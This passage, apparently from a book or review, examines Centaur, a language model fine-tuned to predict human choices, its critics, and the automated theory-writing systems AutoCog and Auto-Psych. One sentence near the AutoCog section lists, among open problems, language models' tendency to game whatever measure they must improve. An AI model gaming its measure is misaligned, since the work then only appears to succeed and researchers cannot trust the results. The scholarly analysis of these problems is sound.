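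Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama, meaning they trained it further on this narrower material. They left its original parameters unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They adjusted the new parameters to raise the probability the model gave to the choices people had made, without regard to how well it predicted the rest of the transcript. Training took about five days on a single processor. Nothing in the procedure specified how people remember, learn or decide.

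### What Centaur predicted

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction by the probability p that the model had given to the choice the person made:

score = −log p, averaged over all choices

A lower score is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58 and the existing cognitive models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models.

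There were 14 of these rival models, each built for a particular kind of task. One was prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between risky options, and several others described how people learn from rewards. Centaur predicted better than its rival in all but one experiment. It also did better on experiments that were not in Psych-101:

| New experiment | What Psych-101 contained | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
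|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt by magic carpet | The same task with spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three slot machines | Versions with two machines or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law school admission test | No logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The cognitive models were at a disadvantage here, because Binz and colleagues fitted them to the most similar experiment in Psych-101 and then applied them unchanged. In the task with three slot machines, the cognitive model did little better than random guessing, which would score 1.10. Still, Centaur needed no refitting for a new task, which makes it useful as a forecaster.

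The 2024 preprint *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* made a stronger claim, calling Centaur "the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition". The psychologist Allen Newell had urged his colleagues to look for a single theory of the whole mind. The version published in Nature in July 2025 drops that sentence. It concludes that researchers can discover models that capture human behaviour in many domains, that such models could guide the development of theories, and that the next step is to turn Centaur into a unified theory.

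### Behaviour without cognition

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note the change and think even the milder claim is mistaken. In their view, Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because a theory of cognition has to specify mental mechanisms and Centaur specifies none. They contrast it with Soar and ACT-R, two long-standing programs in Newell's tradition, which use explicit mechanisms to model many tasks.

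Mechanisms of this kind rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember a long list better than a short one, or to recall a memory more easily the older it gets. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could reproduce either pattern, since it can probably model any data with some statistical regularity. They also argue that if Centaur had predicted badly, no theory of the mind would have been refuted, because the fault could have been in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the network's design or any of its 70 billion parameters. They conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong", a phrase borrowed from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

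Binz and colleagues found that Centaur doesn't fit all behaviour equally well, which seems to count against Orr and colleagues' point. In a study of economic games, it predicted the moves of human players with 64 per cent accuracy but those of artificial players with only 35 per cent. But Orr and colleagues' point also concerns what the same training would have produced from different data. If Psych-101 had come from people whose memories improved with age, Centaur would presumably have learned to predict those people. A theory in which memories fade would have failed, so it gets some credit when it succeeds with real people.

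Binz and colleagues examined the model's internal states for signs of human processing and found that they predicted the brain activity of people playing the treasure hunt better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues reply that these predictions required a separate statistical model for each person and each brain region. They think the result probably shows only that brains and Centaur both keep track of the task.

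In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur for behaviour that no human shows. O'Grady (2025) reports in a Science news article, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, that the team found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. O'Grady also reports that they could get it to respond in one millisecond. Bowers concludes that nobody can trust Centaur to generalise beyond its training data.

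The digit result is more revealing than the reaction-time result. Centaur has the whole transcript available whenever it makes a prediction, so it has no equivalent of the limited memory that makes the task hard for people. The reaction time is a bad forecast, but it is only a number that the model printed as part of a transcript and does not measure how long any process took.

Bowers and colleagues add that even if Centaur had passed these tests, psychologists might have gained no insight into why people behave as they do. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue clock but works quite differently.

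### Shortcuts and a cheaper rival

Centaur might also predict well for reasons that have little to do with the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which it did best. They deleted the instructions in one version and replaced them in another with an order to choose J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. In a third version, they deleted everything except the keys the person had pressed, and Centaur still did better than those models on two of the tasks. It did best with the original transcripts, so it made some use of the context. Liu and Ding infer that it does not really understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their last response.

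The order to choose J proves less than it seems to, because the transcript then showed the participant pressing other keys too, and a sensible human observer would also have concluded that the participant was ignoring the order. The result from the keys alone is harder to dismiss, because Centaur had no information about the options and so cannot have been following how anyone weighed them. Similarly, someone who noticed that the commuter tends to take the same road two evenings running could predict her route without knowing that queues exist.

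In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model needs training on human choices to predict them. They used the treasure hunt, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular place and a second choice there may win a treasure. They tested five general-purpose systems, built on models such as Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1, that could look up information about the task's rewards but had no training on Psych-101. These systems scored between 0.54 and 0.58, where lower is better, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the cognitive model. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that if such systems predict people nearly as well as Centaur does, good prediction is not evidence of a human-like mechanism.

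Their experiment is weaker than their argument. It covers one task and 300 decisions, and they had to estimate each system's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, so they warn against a strict comparison with Centaur. When they removed the information about the current round's reward as a control, the scores of the two systems they report rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about as bad as tossing a coin. Participants learn what they have won only after choosing, so the general systems may have had a hint that neither the participants nor Centaur had.

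The argument doesn't depend on the experiment, though, because different processes can produce the same choices, as the two theories of the commuter showed. Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur directly with four features of the standard theory of how people learn this task. Centaur had only the ability to retain information between the first choice and the outcome. It had no memory limit and did not update its estimates of value after each reward. This is better evidence that Centaur works differently from people, if the standard theory is right about people.

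### What Centaur's makers say

In the Nature paper, Binz and colleagues anticipate a hostile reception, recalling an old worry that a unified model would provoke an "attack of the killer bees" from researchers defending established approaches. The remedy proposed at the time was a cognitive decathlon, in which rival models compete across ten experiments. They say that Centaur has in effect won sixteen such decathlons. This is a good answer to doubts about whether Centaur can predict behaviour, but it doesn't address the objection from Orr and Bowers that a decathlon of predictions tests the wrong thing.

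Binz has also acknowledged that other researchers need to validate the model. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that Binz called the current Centaur "probably the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have". A larger dataset might well improve the model's predictions, but it would not give the model a mechanism that anyone could interpret.

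The two sides disagree less about explanation than their rhetoric suggests. In May 2025, before the Nature paper came out, Binz, Rmus and colleagues wrote in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* that highly predictive models offer "limited insight into the underlying cognitive mechanisms". They wanted to use such a model to find better theories that people can read.

### Scientific regret minimization

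The method they had in mind comes from Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. Psychologists often improve a model by studying its biggest mistakes. In a very large dataset, many of those mistakes are flukes that no theory could have predicted. Agrawal and colleagues therefore use an opaque predictor to pick out the mistakes worth studying:

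1. Train an opaque model, such as a neural network, on a large set of human choices.
2. Fit a simple, readable model to the same choices.
3. Find the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Look for a pattern in those cases and add it to the readable model.
5. Repeat until the readable model predicts about as well as the opaque one, then test any new effects in separate experiments.

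The "regret" is over errors that one could have avoided. Suppose that people's behaviour y is a true regularity f plus random noise with variance σ², and that g is the readable model's prediction. Then:

expected (y − g)² = expected (f − g)² + σ²

A better theory can reduce only the first term on the right. Comparing g with the opaque model's prediction f̂ removes the noise in the data but brings in the opaque model's own errors:

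expected (f̂ − g)² = expected [(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²]

The opaque model is a better guide than the raw data when the last two terms sum to less than σ². This becomes more likely as the dataset grows, because f̂ gets closer to f while the noise in individual choices stays the same. Nobody knows f, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed that they had enough data once the network predicted better than the readable model.

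Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. The readable model's largest error concerned a car heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. More than 99 per cent of the 649 participants who saw this case chose to kill the people. Both the readable model and the network had predicted the opposite, which suggests that the result was noise and that the theory needed no change. The network did reveal other errors, and to correct them the researchers added principles for cases where the two groups differ in age, sex or some other respect. These additions closed much of the gap between the models. The researchers also found three new effects and confirmed them in preregistered experiments.

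### Four experts and two products

The method normally needs a huge dataset for each new experiment. Because Centaur can already predict behaviour in many kinds of task, Binz, Akata and colleagues could use the method on a study with fewer than 100 participants. Participants had to decide which of two products was better, given whether each of four experts approved of each product. They knew how reliable the experts were, from 90 per cent for the best to 60 per cent for the worst.

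The original study had considered three strategies. Participants could count all approvals equally, follow the best expert who distinguishes between the products ("take the best"), or weight the experts' approvals by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and add them up. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in words before answering, to explain the participants' choices. Of the several explanations it produced, the one that caught their attention was that people count approvals and consult the best expert only to break a tie.

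The researchers turned this into a mathematical model and compared it with the others using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of poor fit that also penalises adjustable parameters. The new model scored 181.7, better than the three original strategies but worse than Centaur, which scored 72.5. Binz and colleagues then inspected the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest. In all ten, the participant had picked the product with fewer approvals, which a more reliable expert had endorsed.

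So they replaced the tie-break with a blend. Take the best is equivalent to giving the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and counting approvals gives each of them a weight of 1. The revised model averages the two sets, with a quantity σ between 0 and 1 that can differ from person to person:

weights = σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

Suppose that only the best expert approves of product A, and only the two worst approve of product B. A always gets 1 point, while B gets 2 − 1.625σ. A person will therefore tend to choose A if their σ is above about 0.62, and B if it is lower. This model can be written on one line, and it scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

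Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple strategies and do not add up weighted ratings. The second half of this conclusion goes too far, because the average of two sets of weights is another set of weights. If σ is 0.5, the blend makes the same predictions as adding up the ratings with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The comparison counts against weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but can't show whether people blend two strategies or use one strategy with different weights.

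The evidence for the blend is also not fully independent. Centaur was not trained on data from these participants, but the researchers found the pattern in the participants' choices and then measured the revised model's fit on the same group. Agrawal and colleagues ran new experiments, which provided a stronger check.

### Who supplied the explanation

Centaur's contribution to the blend was small but useful. It helped the researchers find choices to examine by showing that they were predictable, but not why. The explanation came from DeepSeek-R1 and the researchers together. DeepSeek-R1 put the first rule into words, and the researchers chose that rule from several, expressed it as a model, noticed what the ten choices had in common and decided how to revise the rule.

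Most of the human work in this process can be automated. Binz, Rmus and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-32B, do the revising. They wanted to replace what they call the "method of staring", in which researchers look at the errors until they recognise a pattern. They gave Qwen the code of a simple strategy and the choices that Centaur had predicted better than the strategy did, and Qwen returned improved code. After five rounds, the models it produced averaged 80.7, and the best scored 71.7, the same as the blend that the researchers had made by hand.

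The researchers had told Qwen to return code without commentary, so it gave no reasons for its revisions. They interpreted one of the best models as giving extra weight to the most reliable expert, which places it between take-the-best and adding up weighted ratings. The hand-made model lies between take-the-best and counting approvals. The scores give an investigator no reason to prefer either description.

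Unlike Centaur, both models are simple enough for psychologists to use and criticise. But agreement with Centaur is not enough reason to believe that people follow either model, since Centaur's forecasts do not depend on how people reach their choices. Better evidence would come from observing how participants choose, for example by tracking their eyes. Someone who takes the best can stop at the first expert who approves of only one product, while someone who adds up ratings has to look at all four experts' ratings.

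## AutoCog and Auto-Psych, systems that write and test psychological theories

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a theory, then tested it on the same choices that had suggested the improvement. AutoCog and Auto-Psych, two systems from 2026, can collect new data. They write theories as computer programs, design experiments for which rival theories predict different results, recruit people online and rewrite the theories that predict badly. Researchers choose the task and the starting theories, and the systems can then produce a final theory without a psychologist's help.

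### One cycle of AutoCog

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, which uses a single language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to play several roles. Like Binz and colleagues, AutoCog studies how people choose between two products rated by experts, but it can vary the number of experts and their reliability. The researchers write the instructions, limit the form that experiments and theories can take, and supply two starting theories. Each theory consists of a description in words and a program that calculates how likely a person is to choose each product.

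A cycle has four steps:

1. **Design.** The language model argues for one of the theories. It proposes an experiment that this theory should predict better than its rival, and a way of scoring the choices that brings out the difference. It then does the same for the rival. AutoCog simulates both theories and looks for proposals on which their scores would differ reliably with 25 participants.
2. **Recruit.** AutoCog puts both experiments online and recruits 25 people for each, paying them 80 cents apiece to make about 96 choices.
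3. **Judge.** AutoCog simulates a crowd of participants from each theory and compares their scores with those of the real participants, in every experiment so far. The language model reads the comparison and decides which theory to change, and whether to rewrite only its program or its description as well.
4. **Rewrite.** The language model makes up to ten attempts at a replacement. AutoCog keeps an attempt only if it comes closer to all the data so far than the best previous attempt.

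In one demonstration, simulated participants weighted each expert's approval by that expert's reliability. AutoCog started with two other theories, take-the-best and counting approvals. Where those theories disagreed, the participants' choices fell between the two predictions, nearer to counting. The language model inferred that people use both the number of approvals and the experts' reliabilities, and it correctly proposed the weighting strategy.

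*Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which describes a related system, says that AutoCog and Auto-Psych select hypotheses by how well they predict, unlike programs in which a language model chooses between them. This is only partly true of AutoCog, because a language model chooses which theory to replace, though a numerical comparison determines whether the replacement stays. That comparison is a useful safeguard, since the language models that judged explanations in the circuit experiment favoured longer ones and missed errors.

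### Finding strategies that the researchers had planted

Before recruiting anyone, Jagadish and colleagues tested whether AutoCog could find a strategy they already knew. They had programs make the choices and then compared AutoCog's theories with the true strategy on 24 pairs of products:

error = average over all pairs of (predicted share choosing B − true share choosing B)²

A theory that predicts an even split for every pair can never score worse than 0.25.

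When the choices followed take the best, counting approvals or weighting by reliability, the better of AutoCog's two final theories had an average error of 0.0025, compared with 0.066 for the starting theories. The researchers then made some of the choices random. The average error of the two final theories hardly changed when about a quarter of the choices went against the strategy, and it roughly doubled when three-eighths did.

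A second language model compared the mechanisms of the final theories with the true ones and rated their similarity, on average, at only 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, even without noise. This suggests that a theory can reproduce the choices more accurately than it reproduces the strategy behind them. However, the average includes the worse theory from each run and depends on a language model's judgment.

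Psychologists have written a great deal about these three strategies, so Gemini had presumably read about them. The researchers therefore planted six others that nobody would propose as a theory of product choice:

| Planted strategy | Error |
|---|---|
| Alternate between the two products | 0.003 |
| Repeat the previous response | 0.005 |
| Choose at random | 0.014 |
| Follow the least reliable expert who distinguishes between the products | 0.065 |
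| Use only the least reliable expert, and guess if that expert rates both the same | 0.14 |
| Go against the majority of the three familiar strategies | 0.21 |

For each of the first four, AutoCog found the exact mechanism in at least two of three runs. Jagadish and colleagues say it could match the behaviour of the other two if it ran for 20 cycles instead of five. That claim is hard to reconcile with the errors they report for those two, which are both larger than the starting theories' error on the familiar strategies. AutoCog can evidently find theories beyond those Gemini would propose first, but not reliably.

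AutoCog's choice of experiments contributed to its successes. With its own experiments, it recovered "repeat the previous response" in three runs and "follow the least reliable expert" in two. When the researchers replaced those experiments with random ones, it recovered neither in three runs of each.

### One rule for three strategies

Jagadish and colleagues then ran AutoCog for five cycles with 250 people. The experts either approved of a product or did not, and the starting theories were take the best and weighting by reliability. The error of the best theory fell from 0.093 in the first cycle to 0.0097 in the last. The winning theory appeared as early as the second cycle and survived every later experiment. It gives each expert a weight:

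weight = reliability^γ

The power γ (gamma) varies from person to person, between 0 and 10. Suppose four experts have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Only the most reliable approves of product A, and the other three approve of product B.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the 0.9 expert | 1 | 0.9 | 0.349 |
| Weight of the 0.8 expert | 1 | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| Weight of the 0.7 expert | 1 | 0.7 | 0.028 |
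| Weight of the 0.6 expert | 1 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Total for A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Total for B | 3 | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| Favoured product | B | B | A |

When γ is 0, the rule counts approvals, and when it is 1, the rule weights them by reliability. With these four reliabilities, setting γ to 10 gives each expert more weight than all the less reliable experts combined, so the rule favours the same product as take the best for any pair. In this case it favours A, and the change from B to A comes when γ is a little under 5.

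One rule therefore covers, though not always exactly, three strategies that psychologists had treated as rivals. For example, with three experts whose reliabilities are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, the weaker two would still outvote the best one at a power of 10. But the rule is easy to reason with. Anyone who has seen the table can tell that a person with a higher γ gives more weight to the best expert, which is the sort of grasp that de Regt's criterion of intelligibility requires.

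The rule also predicted choices in a study that AutoCog had not used, from more than ten years earlier. Its error there was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for weighting by reliability and just under 0.08 for each of the other two strategies. This is a success, although the error was about four times as large as in the experiments AutoCog had used to develop the rule.

Jagadish and colleagues point out that Binz and colleagues, working with Centaur, had already found a similar model, as had another team that used language models to write theories. Both published after Gemini's training data ended, so AutoCog probably did not copy them. The fact that several searches produced similar models is some evidence that people's weights do vary in this way.

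It is weaker evidence about what goes on in any one person's head. The errors compare the share of people who chose each product. If 60 per cent of a group chose A, everyone may have been unsure, or 60 per cent may have been certain. AutoCog considers differences between people when it judges theories, but the reported errors do not include them. AutoCog also records only choices, and the take-the-best rule favours the same products as weighing up all four experts with a γ of 10. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) lists identifying a model from behaviour among the open problems in this kind of research. Others include language models' tendency to favour familiar theories and to game whatever measure they have to improve.

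### The gap between the words and the program

Psychologists will mostly read AutoCog's descriptions, but the experiments test its programs. AutoCog checks that a program runs and predicts the data, but Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that it does not verify that the program matches its description. They add that psychology as a whole has not solved the problem of translating verbal theories into formal ones.

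The weighting rule shows how the two can come apart. According to its description, a large power "strongly amplifies the most valid cues". In the program, however, a large power makes every weight smaller, because the reliabilities are below 1, and only the ratios between the weights grow. That makes no difference to which product has the higher total, but it does affect how consistently a person chooses it. Apart from occasional random lapses, the program calculates the probability of choosing A as:

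P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (total for A − total for B)))

The number β (beta) measures how closely a person's choices follow the totals. With a β of 5, a person whose γ is 1 favours B by 1.2 and chooses it 99.8 per cent of the time. A person with the same β but a γ of 10 favours A by only 0.21 and chooses it 74 per cent of the time.

If the program had first divided each weight by the sum of all four, these figures would have been 88 and 89 per cent, and the program would have fit the description just as well. Only the version AutoCog wrote implies that people who follow the best expert are much less consistent than people who weigh up everyone's ratings, and this isn't in the description. An investigator who accepts the theory after reading the description therefore accepts something slightly different from what the 250 participants' choices support.

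Human modellers make undeclared choices like this too. The program is only about a dozen lines long, so a psychologist who can code can find them in it. AutoCog also prompts the language model to criticise programs that stray from the kind of theory it asked for, but this is again one language model's output criticising its own work. A program that strays can still win if it fits better, because the score depends only on the data. AutoCog also doesn't reward theories for being simple or easy to interpret, though Jagadish and colleagues hope that having to fit many experiments at once pushes theories in that direction.

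### Diminishing returns, and how new they are

In another run, the experts gave each product a score instead of a yes or no. AutoCog started from the theories "take the best" and "counting". After five cycles it had two theories that predicted equally well, each with an error of 0.018, compared with 0.138 for the starting theories.

In one, which Jagadish and colleagues declared the winner, extra points count for less the higher a rating already is. A rating of x has the value:

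value = (x + s)^α − s^α

Here α (alpha) is between 0.1 and 1, and s keeps the curve from being too steep near zero. If α is 0.5 and s is 1, going from 0 to 1 adds 0.41, and going from 4 to 5 adds 0.21. A person then weights these values by the experts' reliabilities and adds them up. In the other theory, people treat a rating as satisfactory if it reaches a threshold and ignore any further differences. The researchers preferred diminishing returns because more than half of the threshold theory's predictions were close to an even split.

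They then tested the winner on new participants, after registering their predictions and analysis in advance:

| Prediction | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Where diminishing returns disagrees with an older strategy, people choose as it predicts | 50 | 63% of choices against weighting by reliability, 68% against counting, 63% against take the best |
| People prefer a one-point lead low on the scale to a one-point lead high on the scale | 100 | 58%, where chance is 50% |
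| A preference weakens when all the ratings move up the scale | The same 100 | It fell from 77.4% to 74.5% |

The last result is weak. The drop of 2.9 percentage points was significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test (p = 0.036), but the two-sided 95 per cent interval, from −0.3 to 6.1 points, includes zero.

A larger gap is that they did not test the threshold theory, which had done equally well. One trial compared a product rated 1, 4, 2 and 2 with one rated 0, 5, 2 and 2. Someone satisfied by any rating of at least 1 would choose the first product, someone satisfied only by a 5 would choose the second, and anyone with a threshold of 2, 3 or 4 would see no difference. So if lenient people outnumber strict ones, a group that uses thresholds will also favour the product that leads at the low end of the scale. AutoCog's version spreads the thresholds evenly, so it predicts roughly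 no preference when the two experts are equally reliable, and the 58 per cent counts against it. A version with mostly lenient people could still fit the result. The two theories describe quite different ways of thinking, and the follow-up study gives little reason to choose between them.

Jagadish and colleagues call diminishing sensitivity to ratings "a new and confirmed fact about how people decide", but acknowledge in the same sentence that it echoes prospect theory. Diminishing sensitivity is central to that theory, which holds that going from £100 to £200 matters more to people than going from £1,100 to £1,200. They also mention multi-attribute utility theory, an established approach to choosing between options with several features, which already allows the value of a feature to differ from its amount. The older strategies that AutoCog beat were weak competitors here, because take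 the best and counting ignore how far apart two ratings are, and weighting by reliability treats every point alike.

Only the setting of the effect seems to be new. It makes sense for people to value each extra pound less, because it satisfies a less pressing want. But an expert's rating is only evidence about quality, and the researchers scored participants' accuracy by a standard that treats a point as worth the same anywhere on the scale. That people discount high ratings anyway is a modest discovery, perhaps useful to anybody who designs review sites. Gemini's training data surely included a great deal about prospect theory, so AutoCog probably applied a well-known idea to a similar task. Psychologists do this all the time, and the idea still had to hold up in the experiments.

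### Auto-Psych's two loops

Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *AUTO-PSYCH*, separate collecting data from improving theories. In the outer loop, their system chooses what to show people, puts the experiment online and recruits participants. It picks questions by calculating how much the answers should reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right:

expected gain = H(before) − average H(after)

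H is the uncertainty in bits, as in the circuit experiment. If the two theories of the commuter are equally likely, H starts at one bit. On an evening with roadworks and a six-minute delay, the theories predict different routes, so if both predictions are certain, observing her choice reduces H to zero. On a clear evening both theories predict the bridge, so observing her choice leaves H at one bit.

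In the inner loop, Auto-Psych fits every theory to the data collected so far. One language model, the critic, then writes eight statistical tests that it predicts the best theory will fail, such as a test of how often people pick an all-heads sequence. Other models, the theorists, are given the tests that the theory failed and write six new theories per round, for up to five rounds. Each theorist starts with one to three plain sentences and turns them into a program. Some theorists must try a new idea, while others refine an existing theory. The best few theories go back to the outer loop, which designs the next experiment to tell them apart.

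Criticism and reply are part of shared reasoning, and here a language model generates both. But the criticism is limited to differences between a theory's simulated choices and the real ones. It can't include the objection that nobody would think like that, which a colleague would often raise first.

Prystawski and colleagues also checked that Auto-Psych could recover theories they had planted, including "alien" ones in which, for example, a sequence looks more random the more heads it contains. They ran it once on each alien theory, and it came close to recovering them. They suspect these theories were easy to find because they were simple.

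It is still unclear how the outer loop should choose experiments. In recent simulations by other researchers, choosing experiments at random sometimes led to better theories than choosing the ones that best separate existing theories. AutoCog's trial with random experiments suggested the opposite, but it covered only three strategies, with three runs of each.

### Coin flips, pictures and numbers

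Auto-Psych worked on three problems with a long history in psychology, in three separate runs each:

| Problem | What people had to do | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective randomness | Say which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random | Nine experiments with about 40 people each |
| Reference games | Work out which picture a speaker means from one word | Nine experiments with 1,659 people in total, plus published data |
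| Number game | Judge whether a number belongs with some examples, such as 64 with 16, 32, 2 and 8 | 22,680 responses from an existing set of 272,700 |

For the number game, Auto-Psych chose which existing responses to look at instead of recruiting anyone.

On coin flips, the winning theories from all three runs fitted people's choices better than the four published theories they started from. The best one reproduced a pattern that its strongest predecessor missed: people rarely call a sequence of all heads or all tails the more random one, however repetitive the alternative is. Prystawski and colleagues found this pattern by searching the data afterwards, so it needs a separate test. A mistake in their template also meant that participants did not see the sequences in random order.

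In an earlier version of the study, which used only coin flips, different runs produced different explanations of the same behaviour. In one run, the winning theory was that people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. In another, it was that each flip or streak of flips adds evidence that the sequence is random. These are different mental processes, but the predictions of any two winning theories typically differed by no more than about nine percentage points. The prototype theory fit best when Prystawski and colleagues pooled the data, but an investigator who had seen only one of the runs might have been convinced of a different process.

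In the number game, the starting theories assume that people reason almost ideally about evidence. The examples 16, 32, 2 and 8 fit both "even numbers", of which there are 50 up to 100, and "powers of two", of which there are six from 2 to 64. If the examples are a random sample, they are about 4,800 times, or (50/6)⁴, more likely under "powers of two" than under "even numbers". The best new theory keeps this reasoning but treats each example as weaker evidence. If each counted half as much, the ratio would fall to about 69. The theory also gives some ideas, such as "numbers above 50", a higher initial probability.

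### A theory of people who reason about each other

The theories of reference games are the most directly relevant to shared reasoning. Suppose there are three faces: one plain, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. A speaker who may use only one word says "glasses". Most people pick the face with only glasses, because a speaker who meant the face with the hat would have said "hat".

A standard theory, one of those the researchers supplied, quantifies this. A listener who took words literally would choose each face with glasses half the time on hearing "glasses", but would always choose the face with the hat on hearing "hat". The theory assumes that the speaker chooses words in proportion to how well they would work on that listener. If the speaker means the face with only glasses, "glasses" is the only word that fits. If the speaker means the face with both, "hat" works twice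 as well, so the speaker says "glasses" only a third of the time. A listener who reasons about the speaker in this way and hears "glasses" should therefore choose the face with only glasses with a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75 per cent.

In the best theory that Auto-Psych found, the listener thinks about a speaker who is thinking about a listener like the one just described. The theory's listener also expects the speaker to mean pictures with many features and, when a word fits three or four pictures, leans towards those with the fewest or the most features.

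So a machine can write a testable theory of people who take each other's point of view, though Auto-Psych had a lot of help. The researchers included theories of this kind among its starting points, used the prompt to describe the finding about the faces, and had it write in a programming language designed for reasoning about reasoning. Auto-Psych elaborated on the idea that listeners think about speakers rather than discovering it. Writing such a theory also doesn't show that the program reasons about the people it studies the way the listener in its theory reasons about speakers. A theorist needs to represent that reasoning correctly, and researchers can check the representation against what listeners do.

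Prystawski and colleagues tested the theories in a preregistered experiment with 1,108 people, comparing the best theory from each run with the best of the theories that the runs had started from. The theories from runs 1 and 3 predicted the new choices significantly better than the best starting theory (z = 5.64 and 2.66), but the theory from run 2 did not (z = 0.34). Half of the displays were those on which the competing theories disagreed most, and the other half were random. On the random half, the theory from run 2 did slightly worse than the best starting theory. Two successes out of three is a respectable result for theories that nobody had edited, but it shows that a single run can produce a theory that only appears to be an improvement.

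### Fit against simplicity

The winning theory of reference games has 17 parameters, which the system estimates from the data. The theories it started from had at most seven. The winning theory predicted new people's choices, so its advantage does not come mainly from extra parameters fitting accidents in the data. It also scores much better on the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters (70,707 against 72,297 for the best starting theory, where lower is better).

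To find out how much of the complexity was necessary, the researchers had an AI system rewrite each winning theory so that they could switch its parts off. They removed parts one at a time, starting with the one whose loss worsened the fit least, and stopped when the fit became clearly worse. The first five removals from the reference-game theory made almost no difference. One of the discarded parts concerned whether a picture was in colour, although all the pictures were. In the number game, the first removal improved the fit slightly, but after a few removals the fit declined quickly. The reduced coin-flip and reference-game theories still had more parameters than any of the starting theories.

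Auto-Psych's instructions were meant to prevent this. They required theorists to propose one mechanism that a psychologist could read as a single clear claim, and not to combine several rules of thumb. But a theorist refining an existing theory could add one component from another. The theories probably grew this way over several rounds, and they are hard to understand as a whole even though each addition is easy to understand.

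Here again, the explanation in words does not match the program. "Listeners think about what a speaker would have said" is easy to understand, but that explanation was available before Auto-Psych ran. The improvement in prediction comes from combining that idea with about a dozen adjustments, and few people could say what the whole theory implies for a new display without running it. Ai and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in the Island Game, where a correct rule with seven parts made players perform worse.

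A true theory of people may have to be complicated because people are. If listeners really do have all of these habits, a simpler theory that leaves them out is less accurate and perhaps less faithful. The removals partly support this, since some of the parts clearly improve the fit, but they do not show that each part corresponds to something people do. A parameter can improve the fit by standing in for a process that nobody has thought of yet, in which case a longer theory may be a sign that the central idea is wrong.

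Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written theories may fit better than human ones, and may even be shorter, but "still fail to provide satisfying explanations for human psychologists". They leave open whether automated systems can or should aim at anything deeper. They also worry that if everyone relies on the same theorist programs, the field will overlook good ideas that those programs rarely propose.

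The experiments on the illusion of understanding showed that satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation, so a psychologist's dissatisfaction should not settle the matter either. Michie's test would be more informative. One group of psychologists could study the data alone, a second the data with a winning theory's plain sentences, and a third the data with the trimmed program. All three groups could then predict choices on new displays. Neither team reports having tried this. Their tests show how well the programs predict people's choices, but not whether someone who reads the theories can predict them.

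## Programs that reconstruct individual mistakes

AutoCog and Auto-Psych write theories of how people in general choose. A teacher looking at a wrong answer, however, wants to know what that one pupil did. Metagol produced an explanation of this kind for one move in the Island Game, and a newer method has done so for thousands of wrong answers to visual puzzles.

Programs that reconstruct individual mistakes are older than language models. Suppose a pupil answers 52 − 38 with 26. Always taking the smaller digit from the larger would give this answer, because 5 − 3 is 2 and 8 − 2 is 6. Researchers call a consistent but mistaken procedure a bug. Brown and VanLehn describe BUGGY and DEBUGGY, programs that diagnosed bugs in the work of thousands of students and helped to build a large catalogue of subtraction errors. The catalogue could explain a pupil's errors only as combinations of bugs that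 someone had already specified. Brown and VanLehn also called it ad hoc, because they had deliberately put as few limits as possible on how a bug could be described. They wanted a theory that would predict which bugs occur.

Subtraction suits this approach because pupils do many similar sums. If the diagnosis is right, the same pupil should get 44 for 61 − 25, which a teacher can check. In less routine problems, nobody can list the possible bugs beforehand, and a person may face each problem only once.

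### Editing a correct program until it goes wrong

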